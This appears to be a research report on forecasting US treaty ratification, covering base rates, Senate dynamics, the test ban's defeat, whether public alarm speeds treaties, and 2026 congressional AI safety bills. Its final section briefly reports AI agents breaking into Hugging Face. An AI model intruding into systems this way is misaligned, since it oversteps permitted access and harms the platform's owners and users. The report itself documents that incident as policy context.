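For a treaty that needs a statute, a forecaster can start with k = 1.5 and estimate the chance of ratification within five years by reading the original curve at 60/1.5, or 40 months. The United States had ratified 14 of the 31 technology treaties by 40 months, so the forecast is 45 percent, compared with 55 percent (17 of 31) at 60 months.

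| Time after signature | Point to read on the curve | Ratified, all 31 treaties | Ratified, with k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8 months | 19% | 13% |
| 2 years | 16 months | 35% | 23% |
| 5 years | 40 months | 55% | 45% |
| 10 years | 80 months | 61% | 61% |

Setting k at 1.57 gives the same four percentages, so the doubt about the scale hardly matters here. The ten-year figure does not change because the United States ratified none of the 31 treaties between months 66 and 120.

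This first answer needs two corrections. First, the multiplier of 1.5 applies only to the wait for consent. In Kelley and Pevehouse's data, transmittal averaged 1.8 years and the wait for consent another 2.0, so the multiplier lengthens the total from 3.8 years to 4.8, and k for the whole period is about 1.26. Second, 13 of the 31 treaties behind the curve also needed a statute, so the curve already includes part of the delay. The average k across the 31 is (18 × 1 + 13 × 1.26)/31, or 1.11, so the multiplier relative to the curve is 1.26/1.11, or 1.14. Reading the curve at 60/1.14, or 53 months, gives 52 percent.

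That is barely below the original 55 percent, but the United States ratified only three of the 13 treaties within five years (23 percent), compared with 14 of the other 18 (78 percent). Some of the gap arises because most of the 13 date from the years since 1990, when ratification was slower. Much of the rest comes from delays after the Senate vote, while presidents wait for the implementing statute. Kelley and Pevehouse don't count that period.

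For a treaty that needs a statute, the separate records of the 13 and the 18 treaties are a better guide than the multiplier. The multiplier is more useful for things that a table of 31 treaties cannot measure, such as the politics of the committee chair. Even there, forecasters should use it sparingly, because the effects multiply and so do any errors in them. Three factors of 1.5 make a treaty 3.4 times as slow. A chair's politics may also matter for only part of the wait, because chairs change.

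A multiplier can only postpone ratification. If a feature might stop a treaty altogether, the forecaster should also raise p, the never-ratified share in the split curve introduced earlier. The multiplier then applies only to R, the curve for the rest:

S(t) = p + (1 − p) × R(t/k).

Choosing between a higher k and a higher p requires a view about why treaties stall.

### Scarce time or determined opponents

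One common explanation is that opponents have enough power to stop a treaty. In political science, a veto player is a person or group whose agreement is needed for a change. Thimm (2016) argues in *The United States and Multilateral Treaties* that the American system has so many veto players that the country normally stays out of treaties, and that what needs explaining is how it joins any.

Thimm cites a list of 550 treaties relevant to the United States, of which it had ratified 160, or 29 percent. Kelley and Pevehouse found a much higher rate, three quarters, mainly because their data cover only treaties that the United States had signed. Governments tend not to sign treaties they dislike, so the treaties they do sign are much more likely to be ratified. Among 38 treaties that more than half the world's countries had ratified, the United States had joined 63 percent, while the average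 for the Group of Eight large economies was 93 percent.

Veto players clearly decided some cases. In December 2012 the US Senate voted 61 to 38 for the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, short of the required two thirds, even though the treaty required almost no change in American law.

Kelley and Pevehouse think this account leaves out treaties that stall even though they have enough support to pass. Bill Clinton sent the Law of the Sea Convention to the Senate in 1994. Every later president listed it as a priority, and at times more than two thirds of senators seem to have favored it. As a senator, Barack Obama joined a letter urging George W. Bush to send the Senate a tobacco control treaty that the United States had signed in 2004. Six years into Obama's own presidency, the treaty was still at the State Department.

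Their explanation is opportunity cost, the value of what else could be done with the same time. A few opponents can prolong debate on a treaty even when they cannot defeat it. The Senate's leaders would rather spend those days on bills that voters care about, and a president has similar reasons to save political effort for domestic laws. Richard Lugar, a Republican senator who supported many treaties, said in 2009 that leaders of both parties avoided votes to cut off debate because treaties would displace matters of "greater domestic political appeal".

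When the president's party holds more seats, treaties should move faster if opponents' votes are the obstacle, but more slowly if time is, because a president who can pass major domestic laws has better uses for it. Kelley and Pevehouse found that treaties moved more slowly at the first stage. Raising the president's share of seats in Congress from 35 to 50 percent added nearly three years to the predicted median wait for transmittal. In a simpler comparison, presidents sent about 16 percent of the available treaties per year when their party had a majority and 20 percent when it did not, though the difference could be due to chance.

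Both accounts can explain why a treaty that needs implementing legislation would take longer, because a statute takes up floor time and gives the House of Representatives a veto. They differ over how this effect should change with the president's strength. A friendly House should make the statute a smaller obstacle, but Kelley and Pevehouse found that the delay grew as the president's party gained seats. On the simpler reading of their coefficients, a treaty that needs legislation waits about 1.1 times as long as other treaties when the president's party holds 40 percent of seats, 1.6 times at 50 percent and 2.4 times at 60 percent. These figures support the argument about floor time, although they come from the same 21 Congresses.

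A third test compares treaty approvals across the election cycle. The Senate approved an average of 8.5 multilateral treaties in presidential election years, 5.5 in midterm years and 4.2 in other years. Kelley and Pevehouse argue that domestic legislation slows down before a presidential election, which leaves floor time for treaties. A rush to finish work before a Congress ends would not by itself explain the gap between presidential and midterm years, because a Congress ends in both. Concern for a legacy does not seem to explain the pattern either, since the Senate approved no more treaties when a president was leaving office than when one was running again.

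The evidence suggests that opportunity cost explains why treaties that few people oppose, such as the Marrakesh Treaty, wait so long, and that veto players explain why contested treaties fail. A forecaster should raise k for a treaty with little opposition and p when more than a third of senators have serious objections.

### Evidence from other countries

American data cannot show how much the two-thirds rule matters, because every Article II treaty faces it. *Delayed Ratification* (Haftel and Thompson, 2011) compares countries with different rules, using 2,595 bilateral investment treaties that 176 countries signed between 1959 and 2007. These treaties protect companies that invest abroad, and their texts are very similar, so differences in ratification speed mostly reflect the governments.

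About 80 percent of the treaties were in force by 2007. Haftel and Thompson scored each country's approval process from 0, for no vote in the legislature, to 3, for a supermajority in at least one house. They gave each treaty the score of the partner with the harder process, assuming that the slower government determines when a treaty enters into force. In their model, almost all treaties with a score of 0 enter into force within five years, compared with about half of those with a score of 2. The United States, Algeria and Burundi are among the countries that score 3.

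Informal limits on a leader's power also slowed ratification, though less. Faster ratification was associated with a record of ratifying earlier treaties, a larger economy, a military alliance between the partners, and similar voting in the United Nations. Haftel and Thompson think that governments with good information and staff foresee trouble at home or abroad, and so avoid signing treaties that will stall. Contrary to their expectations, partners with a shared colonial history took longer to ratify.

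The American base rate already reflects the Senate's two-thirds rule, so a forecast for the United States needs no extra multiplier for legislative hurdles. Those hurdles matter more when judging the other country in a two-party agreement. The United States and Russia signed an investment treaty in 1992, and the Senate approved it quickly, but the Russian parliament still had not approved it almost twenty years later. Brazil signed fourteen investment treaties in the 1990s and ratified none, whereas Japan had ratified all fifteen it had signed.

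Haftel and Thompson warn that when a treaty has many members, a government may sign for the credit, expecting others to stop the treaty from taking effect, or may delay ratification to gain bargaining power. The effects they found may therefore differ in size for such treaties, although a harder approval process should still slow a country down.

### What presidents pay for votes

A president can sometimes win over a treaty's opponents with concessions, and how much the president must concede depends on their reputation. *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) explains this with a mathematical model of arms control. In the model, a president and a few senators who specialize in defense know whether the other country can be trusted to keep a treaty, but the senator whose vote will decide the outcome does not. A president with a reputation as a hawk, who tends to rely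 on military strength, would sign only a safe treaty, so the signature reassures that senator. A dove, who wants fewer weapons in any case, might sign an unsafe one.

A dovish president therefore needs an endorsement from a hawkish specialist, who can ask for something in return, usually more spending on weapons that the treaty does not cover. Even when other senators know about the deal, they can judge how dangerous the treaty is by the size of the concession, because a specialist would demand far more to endorse a dangerous treaty than a safe one.

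Kreps and colleagues compared two pairs of similar agreements. Richard Nixon won Senate consent to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by 88 votes to 2. He promised new submarines and bombers in the process, but he already wanted them. Jimmy Carter, who had cancelled a bomber and spoken of abolishing nuclear weapons, needed a hawkish senator to vouch for SALT II. Sam Nunn, a conservative Democrat, asked for defense spending to rise by 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, while Carter had requested 3 percent. Carter agreed to about 4 percent on December 12, 1979. Two weeks later the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and after that no concession would have been enough to win consent.

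The second pair shows the same difference. The Senate approved George W. Bush's Moscow Treaty with no votes against it, although the treaty had no inspection system of its own. Obama's New START set a similar limit on warheads and added inspections. To win Republican votes, Obama promised to spend $85 billion over ten years on modernizing nuclear weapons, and the Senate approved the treaty 71 to 26.

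Four agreements cannot prove a general rule, and Kreps and colleagues chose them to illustrate the model. They also note that observers cannot tell a senator's distrust of the other country from a wish to deny the president a victory. Whichever the motive, growing division between the parties should increase the concessions Democratic presidents have to make. Kelley and Pevehouse found no sign that the Senate kept Democratic presidents waiting longer. That is compatible with the model, in which a dove can get a treaty through by making concessions. A forecaster should therefore look at whether a president has something to offer and a credible senator to accept it.

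### The defeat of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty

Clinton lacked such a senator in 1999, when the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. The treaty is the clearest American case of a signed technology treaty that failed to win consent. Clinton was the first leader to sign it, on September 24, 1996, and he sent it to the Senate a year later.

Helms held no hearings on the test ban treaty for two years. The Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium* (1999) reports that he refused to consider it until the committee had voted on two unrelated agreements, one on missile defense and the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, neither of which Clinton had submitted. In the spring of 1999, Senator Jon Kyl and a few other Republicans quietly began collecting votes against the treaty. Bower's *An Invitation to Struggle* (2008)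 notes that the treaty's supporters did not know about this.

All 45 Democratic senators wrote to demand hearings that July. In September Byron Dorgan, one of the treaty's strongest supporters, threatened to obstruct the Senate's other business. According to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, the Democrats were planning a resolution calling for a vote by the end of March 2000. Trent Lott, the Republican majority leader, offered a vote within days instead. He believed that opponents already had enough votes to defeat the treaty. According to the Congressional Record, Helms, who had blocked the treaty since 1997, professed astonishment that the Democrats hesitated.

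They accepted on October 1. The agreement bypassed the Foreign Relations Committee, allowed 18 hours of debate and let each party's leaders offer one amendment. Because the Senate had made the agreement by unanimous consent, any senator could block a change to the date.

The hearings that followed did not help the treaty's chances. The directors of the three nuclear weapons laboratories said the United States was entering "uncharted waters" by maintaining its weapons without testing them. Their support for the treaty depended on full funding for the computer simulations and experiments that would replace tests, and on six safeguards that Clinton had set out in 1995. Under one safeguard, the president would be ready to withdraw from the treaty if officials could no longer certify an important weapon.

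Both parties' leaders soon tried to postpone the vote, and 62 senators signed a letter supporting a delay. Clinton asked in writing for a delay on October 11 but would not promise to wait until 2001. The leaders nearly agreed on a promise with an exception for extraordinary circumstances, but a small group of conservatives objected. A procedural motion that needed only a majority failed by 55 to 45, along party lines.

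On October 13 the Senate voted 48 for and 51 against, with Robert Byrd voting "present". Only four Republicans supported the treaty, which fell 19 votes short of two thirds.

### What a forecaster could have known

When Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate in September 1997, the United States had ratified 11 of the 12 arms treaties in the table that it had signed before this one. With that record, the simple method described earlier gives an 86 percent chance of ratification. One failure does not prove such a forecast wrong, but several facts available at the time should have lowered it.

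The Chemical Weapons Convention is a useful comparison because the same Senate approved it five months earlier, under the same president and committee chair. Much of the table below draws on Bower's comparison of the two cases.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Who negotiated it | Mostly Republican administrations | Clinton's administration |
| American policy beforehand | Law already required destroying the weapons | A pause in testing since 1992 |
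| Interest groups | Chemical manufacturers lobbied for it | No industry in favor, hesitant laboratory directors |
| Effect of American delay | Treaty would start without the United States | Treaty could not start without the United States |
| Republican votes in favor | At least 29 of 55 | 4 of 54 |

The most informative fact was that Clinton, with 45 Democrats, needed the votes of 22 of the 55 Republicans, or 40 percent. A treaty that Republicans had negotiated and industry wanted had just won a little over half of them, after a long campaign and 28 agreed conditions. A treaty without those advantages was unlikely to come close to that share. Clinton would have lost even with the 32 percent of Republicans who later backed New START. That treaty passed because Democrats held more seats in 2010. More seats for the president's party therefore help a contested treaty, whatever their effect on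 the average wait for transmittal.

The rule for entry into force also mattered. The test ban takes effect only after 44 named countries, including the United States, have ratified it, so senators who opposed it could block the whole treaty by doing nothing. Senators who opposed the chemical weapons treaty could not stop it from taking effect, and American companies would have faced trade penalties if the United States stayed out.

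An earlier attempt to ban nuclear tests was another warning that ratification might be difficult. In *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, a report for Congress, Nikitin (2016) writes that Carter came close to a complete ban in the 1970s but backed away after hearing that the United States needed tests to keep its weapons reliable. The laboratory directors raised the same concern in 1999. Bower adds that American negotiators had given up a ten-year exit clause and an allowance for very small tests, either of which might have attracted moderate Republicans.

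Bower attributes the outcomes to presidential leadership. The Clinton administration campaigned hard for the chemical weapons treaty in 1997, with senior officials, retired generals and manufacturers all lobbying senators, but did little for the test ban until the vote was days away. The postponed vote on the chemical weapons treaty in 1996 supports this view. The administration had made little effort beforehand, and the Republican presidential candidate Bob Dole had come out against the treaty. But presidents campaign hardest for treaties they expect the Senate to approve, so the effect of campaigning is hard to measure. A forecaster in 1997 also could not have known how hard Clinton would campaign.

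Kelley and Pevehouse's factors would have revealed only part of the risk. They correctly predict a delay under Helms. They also suggest that a Democratic president would send the treaty to the Senate early, and Clinton took one year when the average was nearly two. But their models don't distinguish this treaty from one that passes after a few years. Counting likely votes and looking for a Republican sponsor would have revealed more of the risk.

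The treaty's failure was easier to predict than the vote. In 1997 the most likely outcome was that the treaty would sit in committee, and it would have if Dorgan had not forced the issue and Lott had not seen an opportunity. After the Senate rejected the treaty, it went back to the committee. Obama promised in April 2009 to pursue ratification "immediately and aggressively", but the Senate held no hearing on the treaty in that Congress or in either of the next two.

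## Testing whether public alarm speeds a treaty up

Most of the factors described so far lengthen a treaty's wait. Public alarm is the factor people most often expect to shorten it. Salience, meaning how much attention and alarm an issue draws from the public and politicians, could win over senators who would otherwise vote no, or persuade Senate leaders to give a treaty the floor time they usually deny it. If either effect is large, a forecaster who expects a frightening AI incident should move far from the base rate.

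### A forecast that starts from alarm

In 2023 Oliver Guest, of the research group Rethink Priorities, quantified this expectation in a forecast about an agreement between the United States and China on training runs, the large computing jobs that produce AI models. The two governments would ban runs likely to produce powerful systems with harmful goals. Inspectors and monitoring devices on chips would check compliance, and members would keep advanced chips away from countries that stayed out. Guest thought such an agreement would need a "risk awareness moment", a point after which concern about extreme risks is so high that extreme measures become possible, though not inevitable.

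Guest put the chance of serious negotiations at about 40 percent if such a moment came for leaders and the public in both countries and advocates campaigned hard for the agreement. This combined a 60 percent chance that the United States and some allies would settle on a common proposal with a 70 percent chance that serious talks with China would follow. If they did, Guest expected a signed agreement about four years after the alarm, with a 90 percent range of two to eight years. Together, the 40 percent chance and the four-year estimate imply roughly a 20 percent chance of a signature within four years, even if no catastrophe interrupts the talks.

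The four years began as a weighted average of five reference classes.

| Past agreements | Weight | Mean years | What the clock measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear arms control between Washington and Moscow | 10% | 3.4 | Start of formal talks to signature |
| First agreements on a major category of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 | Start of formal talks to signature |
| Nuclear safeguards agreements of richer countries | 20% | 9.4 | Joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty to entry into force |
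| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 | First written proposal to signature |
| Multilateral security agreements since 1945 that a great power proposed | 30% | 3.2 | First written proposal to signature |

The average is 4.5 years, or 3.3 without the safeguards agreements, under which international inspectors check a country's nuclear material. Guest shortened the 4.5 years to four, mainly because frightened leaders should negotiate faster. Two smaller adjustments partly offset this, because AI is somewhat harder to verify than nuclear weapons and governments have made fewer agreements since the Cold War.

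Four of the five classes measure only negotiation. The fifth, the safeguards class, runs past signature but stops at entry into force, so none of them covers the time a country takes to write a treaty into its own law. Guest judged that stage separately, giving the agreement a 70 percent chance of being either completely in force or mostly followed informally within six months of signature. Guest argued that leaders alarmed enough to sign would comply almost at once, perhaps even while still negotiating. Guest had not looked for past cases of how long verification takes to set up, and thought two more months of work might move the 70 percent to between 40 and 80.

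The figures from the 31 technology treaties are far lower for the stronger half of that claim. Three of the treaties (10 percent) bound the United States within six months, but none of the 13 that needed a new statute did. For those 13, the method used earlier gives an estimate of about 7 percent, with a 95 percent range reaching up to 23 percent. An agreement on training runs would have to bind private companies, so it would probably need a new statute too.

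"Informally mostly followed" is a much weaker endpoint than domestic law, and governments have often met it before signing a treaty. The United States ended its germ weapons program more than two years before it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. It stopped testing nuclear weapons four years before it signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and has not resumed, so the test ban counts as a success on this measure even though the Senate rejected it.

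The weak endpoint suits Guest's question of whether an agreement could reduce the danger in time. But a government can follow a treaty informally only in matters it controls. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, officials could open military sites to inspectors without a statute, but they needed one to open private plants. Companies carry out the largest American AI training runs, so informal compliance with an AI treaty would depend on their cooperation or on powers that officials already had.

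### Seven agreements that followed a shock

The next table covers seven agreements that the United States signed or revived after a shock, or while political leaders were paying the subject unusual attention. Months are counted from signature, or from adoption for the Physical Protection Amendment. The last column shows how many of the 31 technology treaties the United States ratified in less time.

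| Agreement | Source of alarm or attention | Months to Senate consent | Months to statute | Months to ratification | Faster among the 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban | Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | 1.6 | None needed | 2.2 | 0 |
| Early Notification | Chernobyl, 1986 | About 23 | None needed | 23.8 | 10 |
| Terrorist Bombings | September 11, 2001 | 46.7 | 53.4 | 53.4 | 16 |
| Terrorist Financing | September 11, 2001 | 22.8 | 29.5 | 29.5 | 12 |
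| Nuclear Terrorism | Summits from 2010 | 36.4 | 116.6 | 120.5 | 19 |
| Physical Protection Amendment | Summits from 2010 | 38.6 | 118.8 | 120.7 | 20 |
| Kyoto Protocol | Climate change, 1990s | No vote | None passed | Not ratified | 25 |

The United States ratified four of the seven (57 percent) within five years, compared with 55 percent of the 31 technology treaties. With only seven cases, the uncertainty range for the first figure is 24 to 84 percent, so the comparison is compatible with a large effect or none. The individual cases are more informative because alarm affected different stages in each.

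### Nuclear testing and the Cuban missile crisis

The Limited Test Ban Treaty is the best case for the idea that alarm speeds treaties up. In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They signed the treaty nine months later, and the United States ratified it 66 days after that, faster than any other treaty in the first table. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* links the crisis to the treaty. After the crisis, Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, returned to the idea of a test ban in private letters. Kennedy announced a new round of talks in June 1963, and negotiators in Moscow finished in less than two weeks.

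Those two weeks followed eight years of talks that began in May 1955. Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* credits the long discussion with clarifying each side's views and narrowing their disagreements. The negotiators also left out underground tests, because banning those would have required inspections on Soviet territory, which Moscow regarded as a cover for spying. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, notes that underground tests then became routine and helped both countries keep developing nuclear weapons. Guest's agreement could not save time this way, because it would depend on intrusive inspection.

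Senate support began to form before the treaty existed. At the end of May 1963, according to an IAEA account, 34 senators proposed a resolution urging a partial ban. If Moscow refused, they wanted the United States to stop testing in the air and under water anyway. Kennedy still had to persuade a worried public and a divided Senate over the following months. Senators held long hearings and debated the treaty on the floor for almost three weeks before approving it 80 to 19. Few treaties get that much floor time, and the crisis is a likely reason this one did. No statute was necessary because the treaty bound only the government.

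Alarm had worked against a test ban only two years earlier. From November 1958 the two countries had halted testing without a treaty for almost three years, until each government suspected that the other was gaining an advantage. By July 1961 Kennedy's advisers feared that the Soviet Union was testing in secret, and Americans favored new tests by two to one in a Gallup poll. The Soviet Union announced in August that it would resume testing, and set off 31 explosions in three months. The United States resumed atmospheric tests in April 1962. People tend to want limits on a technology they fear, but they may oppose limits if they fear that a rival is ahead.

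### Chernobyl and the duty to warn

After the reactor at Chernobyl exploded on April 26, 1986, the Soviet government said nothing in public for two days while radioactive dust drifted over Europe. Five months after the explosion, governments adopted the Early Notification Convention, which requires a country to warn others of a nuclear accident that may send radiation across its borders. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*, it entered into force on October 27, 1986, a month after it opened for signature. Only three governments had to consent for it to take effect.

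The United States signed on the first day but took almost two years to ratify. The United Nations' *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1988) gives September 19, 1988, as the date the United States deposited its ratification. The 24-month wait was slightly longer than the median of about 20 months for technology treaties signed before 1990. The convention required no new statute and little else from the United States. Alarm seems to have sped up the drafting and the first ratifications abroad, while the Senate and the State Department worked at their normal pace.

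Some governments complied before they ratified. According to an IAEA list of declarations, the Byelorussian Soviet republic, where much of the fallout landed, provisionally accepted the convention's duties from the day it signed. We can't tell whether the United States would have complied informally, because the duty applies only when an accident happens and the country had none to report in those two years.

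Chernobyl could also support a comparison between countries. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* lists the dates for each government. Austria, among the most heavily contaminated countries in western Europe, ratified after 17 months. Australia, far from the fallout, took 12. Algeria signed in September 1987 and ratified in January 2004. Three countries are too few to show a pattern, but the convention has more than 130 parties. Because scientists have mapped the fallout in detail, a researcher could check whether countries with more of it ratified sooner, after allowing for wealth and each country's approval rules.

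### The terrorism conventions and September 11

The conventions on terrorist bombings and terrorist financing are the clearest examples of public alarm speeding up a stalled treaty. *Senate Executive Report 107-2* describes the bombings convention as an American initiative that followed attacks on US troops in Saudi Arabia and on civilians in Tel Aviv and Jerusalem. The United States signed it in January 1998, and Clinton sent it to the Senate 20 months later. The United States signed the financing convention in January 2000, and Clinton sent it to the Senate that October with a letter about cutting off funding for international terrorism (US Senate, 2000). The Senate had approved neither convention by September 11, 2001.

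The pace changed after the September 11 attacks. On October 25, George W. Bush sent Congress a bill to implement both conventions, with a message printed in the *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (2001). A House subcommittee took up the bill on November 14, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Implementation of the International Convention for the Suppression of Terrorist Bombings* (2001). On December 5, the Senate consented to both conventions, 85 days after the attacks, and the House passed the bill two weeks later.

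The Senate took another six months to pass the statute. In June 2002 a speaker in the Congressional Record blamed an anonymous Republican "hold", a senator's notice that they will object if leaders try to pass a bill by unanimous consent. The speech was partisan, but the vote suggests that few senators opposed the bill. Voteview's *107th Congress > Senate > Vote 534* (2002) records that it passed on June 14 by 83 votes to 1. Bush signed it on June 25, and the United States ratified both conventions the next day. Even after the September 11 attacks, the implementing bill took more than three times as long as the Senate's consent to ratification.

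A forecaster using the curve on September 10, 2001 would have thought it unlikely that the United States would ratify either convention by the next June, but it ratified both. By then the bombings convention had been waiting for 44 months and the financing convention for 20. Of the 31 technology treaties, 16 were still unratified after 44 months, and the United States ratified only one of those (6 percent) in the following nine and a half months. After 20 months, 22 were unratified, and it ratified three of them (14 percent) in the same length of time. However, the bombings convention's total wait from signature was ordinary, at 53 months against a median of 51 for the technology treaties.

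Part of the change may have come from the Democrats taking control of the Senate in June 2001, three months before the attacks, when Joe Biden replaced Jesse Helms as chair of the Foreign Relations Committee. The same 2002 speech included a complaint that the Republican-controlled Senate had done nothing about the bombings convention. Kelley and Pevehouse's estimate for conservative chairs also suggests that the two treaties would have moved faster under Biden even without the attacks, though hardly within 85 days.

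The government's quickest responses came outside the conventions. On September 28 the United Nations Security Council ordered every country to make financing terrorism a crime, an order that binds governments without ratification. In October Congress passed the Patriot Act, which created new powers against terrorist financing. Many of the duties in the financing convention therefore applied in practice well before the United States joined it.

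### Summits, climate change and slow attention

The Nuclear Terrorism Convention and the Physical Protection Amendment addressed a similar fear, that terrorists might obtain nuclear material. The Senate consented to both in September 2008. Obama then made the subject a personal priority and hosted the first Nuclear Security Summit in April 2010. Leaders met again in 2012 and 2014. Congress passed the implementing statute on June 2, 2015, more than five years after the first summit.

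The House had passed implementing bills in 2012 and 2013, but neither got through the Senate. The text finally passed as part of the surveillance reform act mentioned earlier, which Congress had reason to finish quickly because several older surveillance powers had expired the day before. The summits kept presidents and diplomats interested but gave senators no comparable deadline. Informal compliance was hardly in doubt during the wait, since federal rules already required guards and barriers at civilian nuclear sites.

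The Kyoto Protocol on climate change was among the best-known treaties of its time, but the attention did not help it in the Senate. In July 1997, months before negotiators finished the text, senators voted 95 to 0 for a resolution against signing any agreement that would seriously harm the economy or set new limits for rich countries but none for developing ones. The Clinton administration signed the protocol in November 1998 but, as happens with 9 percent of signed treaties, never sent it to the Senate. George W. Bush abandoned it in 2001, and Congress passed no statute to carry it out. The protocol set an American target of 7 percent below 1990 emissions for 2008 to 2012, but emissions in those years were above the 1990 level.

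The Kyoto Protocol drew public attention without a sudden emergency, and the nuclear security agreements had the attention of heads of government without much public fear. Neither shortened the wait between signing and domestic law. Public alarm, if it speeds treaties up at all, does so after an acute shock, and the effect is strongest for Senate consent to a treaty that is already drafted. Congress was slower to pass statutes.

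### Why the test is weak

The table lists seven agreements but only three sudden shocks, one of which accounts for two of the agreements. Four of the seven are also among the 31 technology treaties, so comparing the seven with the base rate partly means comparing those four with themselves.

The choice of cases is a larger problem, because the table includes only signed agreements and omits shocks that led to no treaty. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Switzerland proposed amending the main treaty on reactor safety. The attempt failed, and in 2015 governments settled for a non-binding declaration. The COVID-19 pandemic alarmed almost every government at once, yet member states of the World Health Organization adopted their pandemic agreement only in May 2025, more than five years after the pandemic began. By then the United States had left the talks.

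Across Cuba, Chernobyl, Fukushima and COVID-19, Guest's estimate of four years looks reasonable for a demanding agreement, and so does a less than even chance that talks start. Governments signed agreements within a year of Cuba and Chernobyl, but both agreements were narrow. Governments had already been negotiating over nuclear tests for eight years before they signed the test ban, and the Early Notification Convention required little more than a message about an accident.

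Alarm can also strengthen a treaty's opponents. People who expect a new restriction to hurt them have the most reason to organize when it looks likely to pass, as the US Senate's 95 to 0 vote before Kyoto suggests. A little-known treaty, such as the Marrakesh Treaty, may have no opponents.

Guest's definition makes the forecast hard to disprove. A risk awareness moment is the point at which extreme measures become possible, so if governments do nothing after a frightening event, a defender can say the moment had not yet come. A fair test would specify in advance what counts as evidence that the moment has come, such as a given share of the public naming AI as a top concern or a given number of senators sponsoring a bill.

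Large statistical studies would be better evidence than a handful of cases, but the main results of the studies described earlier concern other factors. A study of public attention would need a yearly measure of it for each treaty in each country, perhaps from news stories or polls. It would also have to separate public alarm from governments' promotion of treaties they already intend to ratify, since that promotion also produces news stories.

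Research on American policy in general gives some reason for caution. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared 1,779 proposed policy changes with the views of different groups and found that average citizens' preferences had almost no independent effect after accounting for those of affluent people and organized interests. Other researchers dispute this, partly because middle-income and affluent Americans usually want the same things. None of this work was about treaties, where the two-thirds rule gives a determined minority even more power.

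### Alarm about AI in 2026

Public concern about AI was high by late 2026. In July AI agents made by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and in September people in the industry warned publicly about the dangers of their most advanced systems. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 percent of Americans wanted the government to set safety guardrails for AI. Seventy-four percent did not trust the leaders of AI companies, and more than half expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives.

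No signed AI treaty is before the Senate to test, but Congress did have AI safety bills. They are a fair proxy for the legislative stage, since an agreement on training runs would need a similar statute. The table lists the main proposals and their status at the end of September.

| Sponsors | What the bill would do | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Obernolte and Trahan (House) | Make large developers publish safety frameworks, and override state laws on AI development for three years | No floor vote |
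| Hawley and Blumenthal (Senate) | Create an Energy Department program to test advanced AI, including for loss of control | Sponsors pressing for a vote |
| Lieu and Moran (House) | Require a "kill switch" and let Homeland Security order shutdowns | No floor vote |
| Kennedy (Senate) | Require a kill switch that companies control | Blocked by one objection |
| Thune and Klobuchar (Senate) | Set national rules on AI innovation and accountability | Not yet introduced |
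| Sanders (Senate) and Casar (House) | Ban "superintelligence" permanently and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence | Newly announced |

Prospects for an AI safety bill looked promising in early September. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators from both parties might introduce a bill within a week. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the senators were discussing a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. On September 15, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) described Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on their bill.

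Two weeks later the talks had stopped. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, the Democrat working with him, agreed that the committee would not act before the November election. Cruz said the two parties had not agreed on the bill. By then, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election dealt with electricity costs.

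Kennedy's bill shows that one senator's objection can stop a measure with broad public support. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate on September 16 to pass it by unanimous consent, the procedure the Senate had used to approve the Marrakesh Treaty and pass its statute. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. He said that a broad mandate might cover search engines and medical software, and proposed a committee to study the risks instead. Kennedy replied that another study would only add delay, according to Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Kennedy had told Everett and Gold, for *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026), that a broader AI bill would be impossible before the election and probably in the weeks after it.

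Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) gives evidence for both explanations of why treaties stall, scarce floor time and real disagreement. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, mentioned the tight schedule and other priorities. Others disagreed about the substance. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was weak. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, thought companies could regulate themselves and that the country would lose its "edge to China" under a moratorium. Donald Trump called the fears a "hoax".

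The most ambitious bill came eight days after that report and went well beyond what the bipartisan group was discussing. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, quotes Bernie Sanders saying he would rather be called an alarmist than be "asleep at the wheel". Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes the sponsors as leading progressives taking a stand against one type of AI. Strong alarm can increase support for moderate proposals, but it can also produce stronger ones that are harder to pass.

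Johnson's argument about China would apply differently to Guest's agreement, because a domestic law restrains only American companies, whereas an agreement with China would restrain both sides. The senators who opposed Kyoto wanted climate treaties to do the same. The failure of a domestic bill therefore does not prove that a treaty's implementing bill would fail. The objection might return as doubt about whether inspectors could detect Chinese cheating.

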